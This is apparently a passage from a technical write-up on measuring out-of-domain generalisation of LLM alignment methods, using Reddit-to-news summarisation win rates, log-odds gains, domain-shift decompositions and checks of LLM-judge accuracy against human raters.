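Before any alignment training, Llama-3.1-8B won 44.97 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 15.96 per cent on news, a gap of 29.0 points. DPO widened the gap by only 2.8 points.

DPO added 44.9 percentage points over the untrained model on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so 94 per cent of the gain seems to have carried over to news. But percentage points understate gains when scores are near 90 per cent. In log-odds, DPO raised the score from −0.20 to 2.18 on Reddit and from −1.66 to 0.33 on news. These are gains of 2.38 and 1.99, so about 83 per cent carried over.

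The table applies the same calculation to all six methods, using the Llama policies trained only on Reddit data.

| Method | Gap (points) | Gain on Reddit (points) | Gain on news (points) | Gain on Reddit (log-odds) | Gain on news (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.5 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| DPO | 31.8 | 44.9 | 42.1 | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| KTO | 30.0 | 36.1 | 35.1 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| ORPO | 25.7 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
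| PPO | −15.4 | −0.7 | 43.7 | −0.03 | 2.05 |
| GRPO | 3.8 | 17.6 | 42.8 | 0.72 | 2.02 |

KTO helped about as much on news as on Reddit, so its 30-point gap does not show a serious failure to transfer. Its gain on news was slightly smaller in points and slightly larger in log-odds. SFT and ORPO also have large gaps, but both helped more on news than on Reddit by either measure.

This adjustment subtracts the same 29 points from every Llama method's gap, so it can't change the order of the methods. It does change what a 30-point gap means, and it matters when a paper compares policies built on different base models.

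The results for OLMo make it doubtful that stronger references explain most of untrained Llama's gap between Reddit and news. Untrained OLMo-3-7B won 41.8 per cent on Reddit and 39.1 per cent on news, against the same references and with the same judge. Stronger references should lower both models' log-odds of winning by about the same amount, but Llama's fell by 1.46 and OLMo's by 0.11. The references could explain most of Llama's gap only if OLMo were much better at news than at Reddit posts.

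More likely, untrained Llama was bad at this task. An untrained model may, for example, continue a long article instead of summarising it. If so, part of every method's gain on news came from learning what a summary is, which would help explain why even the weakest method gained 19 points there.

A more direct test of the references would be to replace both sets with summaries from one strong model and rescore the same policies. If the gap shrank for every policy, the original references were part of the cause.

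### Comparing with a policy trained on the new domain

An untrained model shows how much training helped, but not how well a policy could have done on news. As with reward models, a second model trained on the new domain can show that. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the ordinary gap the source drop and split it into two parts:

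$$\underbrace{SS - ST}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{(TT - ST)}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{(SS - TT)}_{\text{in-domain difference}}$$

In each two-letter label, the first letter is the training domain and the second is the test domain, with S for source and T for target. The target drop, TT minus ST, can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on a new one, where a model trained on the new domain scores 70. The original model transferred well, and its score fell because the new domain is harder.

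Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts with 21 models on seven tasks. One task was summarising Reddit posts, with shifts between topics such as fitness and politics. For fine-tuned models on this task, the difference between the two topics' in-domain scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how far a model's score fell on a new topic. A model's score on a new topic correlated at 0.77 with the score of a model trained on that topic, but at only 0.06 with its own in-domain score. The models were small and older, and their summaries were scored by similarity to a reference summary, so the figures may not hold for win rates.

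Karouzos and colleagues also trained SFT policies on news, which makes it possible to split the SFT gap into two parts. With Llama, the news-trained policy won 54.9 per cent of comparisons on news, and the Reddit-trained policy won 36.1 per cent. This target drop accounts for 18.8 points of the Reddit-trained policy's 23.5-point gap, and the in-domain difference between the two policies accounts for the other 4.7. With OLMo, the news-trained policy won 38.2 per cent on news and the Reddit-trained policy won 39.0 per cent, so none of the 4-point gap comes from training on the wrong domain.

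The 18.8 points still overstate Llama's transfer problem. The news-trained Llama policy won 66.2 per cent of comparisons on Reddit, more than the 59.6 per cent of the policy trained on Reddit. News summaries were apparently better training material for both domains, perhaps because Reddit users write theirs carelessly. Averaging the target drops in the two directions removes this advantage:

$$\frac{(54.9 - 36.1) + (59.6 - 66.2)}{2} \approx 6.1$$

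On average, training on the same domain as the test added about 6 points. The average source drop over the two directions is also 6.1, because the domains' difference in difficulty cancels out. Training in both directions is a good test for any method, but it takes a lot of resources, and human preference data for the new domain often don't exist.

Published benchmarks may also exaggerate how much performance models lose in new domains. *WILDS* (2020), a well-known collection of real-world distribution shifts, deliberately included datasets on which standard models' performance dropped a lot and left out others on which it didn't.

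### A judge that is less accurate on the new domain

A judge can create a gap even when nothing about the policy or the references changes. Let p be the true win rate and a the probability that the judge picks the response people prefer, whichever side it is on. The formula for judge errors given earlier then simplifies to

$$w = 0.5 + (2a - 1)(p - 0.5)$$

where w is the win rate the judge reports. Suppose the true win rate is 70 per cent in both domains. A judge that is right 80 per cent of the time reports 62 per cent, and one that is right 65 per cent of the time reports 56 per cent. If the judge's accuracy falls from 80 to 65 per cent between Reddit and news, the policy appears to have a gap of 6 points.

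For a weak policy the error goes the other way. With a true win rate of 30 per cent in both domains, the same judge gives measured win rates of 38 per cent on Reddit and 44 per cent on news, a gap of −6 points. The weaker policy seems to generalise better, but only because the judge is less accurate on news, and lower accuracy moves every measured win rate closer to 50 per cent.

Accuracies of 65 and 80 per cent are realistic. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often a judge agreed with medical experts, with rates from 66 to 96 per cent. In the summarisation tests by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with existing human labels on 71.7 per cent of pairs for Reddit and 65.5 per cent for news. By the formula above, that difference would lower the measured win rate on news by only 2.5 points for a policy with a true win rate of 70 per cent. People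 also agreed with each other less often on news (about 66 per cent, against 70 for Reddit), so the judge may not have been any worse there.

Judge accuracy can also fall much further for one policy than for another. On Fiedler's scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect marking), Gemma 4 31B scored 0.67 in maths and 0.53 in biology when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5, but 0.64 and 0.18 when it marked answers from Gemma 3. A single accuracy figure per domain would not show this difference.

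### Checking the judge against people

To find out whether the judge has become less accurate, people need to label a sample of the judge's comparisons in both domains. Kirk and colleagues did this for their SFT and PPO policies, with two people labelling 25 prompts per policy in each domain.

| Policy | Reddit, GPT-4 | Reddit, people | News, GPT-4 | News, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% | 40% | 8% | 30% |
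| PPO | 40% | 48% | 24% | 30% |

The check was large enough to show that GPT-4 was a reasonable judge overall, but too small to show whether SFT or PPO has the smaller gap between domains. SFT's gap on these prompts is 32 points and PPO's is 16 when GPT-4 judges, so PPO seems to generalise much better. The human verdicts favour SFT, with a gap of 10 points against PPO's 18. With 25 prompts per domain, the standard error of each gap is up to about 13 points.

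Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators on engineering and cooking questions, using 60 pairs and three annotators in each domain. The judge's agreement with the annotators averaged 71 per cent on engineering and 72 per cent on cooking. The annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on engineering and 77 per cent on cooking, so the judge matched human agreement on engineering and fell slightly short on cooking.

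With 60 pairs per domain, even a fall in accuracy from 80 to 65 per cent would not quite be statistically significant. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall that large would require about 135 pairs per domain.

The choice of human raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares a Qwen judge's scores with expert and crowdworker ratings of the same 1,600 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Larger judges agreed more with the experts, but no judge, large or small, agreed with the crowdworkers.

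The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't rating at random. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which makes the ratings useless for ranking systems. The experts had seen each other's scores before their second round of rating, and Narayanan doesn't claim to know why the groups differ. Still, a researcher who checked the judge against crowdworkers on Reddit and against experts on news could easily mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between the domains.

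### A judge with knowledge of the domain

People and judges can agree and still miss the same problem. When a Reddit user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a policy trained on engineering answers explained it in terms of fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. A cook would more likely have mentioned the gravy, but the answer is logical, and an ordinary judge accepts answers like it as helpful.

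Karouzos and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of instructions for GPT-5-nano, telling it to act as a culinary expert, look for ordinary kitchen terms, and penalise engineering jargon. They then scored the same kinds of Llama policy on cooking questions again.

| Policy | Ordinary judge | Domain-aware judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.1% | 57.1% | −3.0 |
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.5% | 57.6% | −3.8 |
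| SFT on cooking | 64.9% | 61.5% | −3.5 |
| SFT on cooking, DPO on engineering | 64.7% | 61.9% | −2.8 |
| SFT on the teacher's cooking answers | 76.0% | 77.6% | +1.6 |
| SFT and DPO on the teacher's cooking answers | 75.5% | 79.0% | +3.5 |

The two policies trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points. With the ordinary judge, the DPO policy's gap between engineering and cooking was −0.7 points, so it seemed to transfer without loss. With the domain-aware judge on cooking, the gap rose to 3.1 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the gaps on these questions were near zero partly because the ordinary judge was insensitive.

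However, the policy trained by SFT on real cooking answers also lost 3.5 points, and it had no engineering style to penalise. The new instructions specify a "professional culinary persona", and Reddit users who answer cooking questions don't always sound professional. The domain-aware judge may have partly rewarded the teacher model's polished tone. The human check can't settle this, because the annotators didn't need to know about cooking and answered the same general question about helpfulness as the ordinary judge. Experienced cooks could compare the answers on which the two judges disagree.

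### Choosing by the gap or by the out-of-domain score

The Llama policies trained with GRPO and PPO on Reddit data have almost the same win rate on news, 58.8 and 59.7 per cent. PPO still ranks far ahead if the policies are judged by the smallest gap (Reddit win rate minus news win rate), mainly because it won only 44.3 per cent on Reddit, against GRPO's 62.6.

The best argument for using the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores is that an out-of-domain score alone mixes general quality with transfer. Models that do better in-domain usually do better out-of-domain too, so a high score on news may come from general quality and be weak evidence of transfer. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) compares in-domain and out-of-domain performance for this reason. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask next year may reasonably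 care about transfer itself, since a method that worked under one shift may work under the next.

A simple subtraction is a crude way to remove the effect of in-domain quality. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses a better measure, called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big)$$

Here acc_in and acc_out are model f's in-domain and out-of-domain accuracies, and β is the out-of-domain accuracy expected from the in-domain accuracy. Researchers estimate β by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of many ordinary models' accuracies. A model with positive effective robustness does better on out-of-domain data than expected from its in-domain score.

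The same idea works for win rates. SFT, ORPO, KTO and DPO, the four methods here that learn from fixed data, lie close to a straight line when the log-odds of their news win rates are plotted against those for Reddit. This line predicts news win rates of about 37 per cent for GRPO and 29 per cent for PPO, and their actual rates are 22 and 31 points higher. Four policies are far too few for a reliable line, but the result supports the view that the reinforcement learning methods transferred differently.

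PPO still comes out ahead of GRPO because its poor Reddit score lowers the predicted out-of-domain score it has to beat. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) adds the condition that a method must also raise the out-of-domain score itself, which rules out methods that only got worse in-domain. PPO meets this condition because its win rate on news is 24 points higher than the SFT model's.

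The net transfer score that Le and colleagues use for reward models handles PPO better, because it subtracts any in-domain loss. With the SFT policy as the baseline, GRPO scores 22.7, DPO 22.0 and PPO 8.4, because PPO lost 15.3 points on Reddit. GRPO and DPO score almost the same, although their gaps differ by 28 points.

The case for the plain out-of-domain score is simpler, because someone who wants a news summary benefits from a good one however well the same policy summarises Reddit posts. A policy that wins 20 per cent of comparisons in both domains has no gap but does badly in both. The plain score also avoids most of the problems described above, because every policy is tested on the same news articles, with the same references and judge. Stronger references lower all the win rates but usually don't change the ranking.

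The plain score is a better basis than the gap for choosing a method when the developer knows where the policy will be used. On news, DPO, GRPO and PPO score within 2 points of one another, so the choice between them should depend on other things, such as cost or variety. If the future prompts are unknown, scores on several new domains are more useful than one gap. The gap is most useful as a reason to investigate, since a large one may mean that the policy has overfitted or the judge has stopped working.

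### Comparing two methods directly

Comparing the two policies head-to-head on the same new prompts avoids still more of these problems, because it needs no reference responses. If the judge is less accurate on news but favours neither policy, the win rate moves towards 50 per cent, but the same policy stays ahead.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the Llama results imply that DPO would beat GRPO in about 84 per cent of direct comparisons on Reddit posts and 49 per cent on news. DPO is therefore clearly better for Reddit posts, while neither method is better for news. These percentages are easier to act on than gaps of 31.8 and 3.8 points.

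Even in a head-to-head comparison, the judge may favor one policy's style, and this bias may be stronger in one domain than in the other. People should therefore label a random sample of the pairs the judge compared, ideally 100 or more in each domain. These annotators should be the same kind of people in both domains and know enough about each to notice, for example, a cooking question answered as if it were an engineering question. The paper should report who they were.

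Close results need more human labels. In Fiedler's maths test, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were practically tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. Both judges scored Gemma 3 about 4 points lower, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie, even though neither judge was clearly more accurate on one model than on the other. When the lead in a judge's scores is that small, there must be enough human labels to confirm it without the judge.
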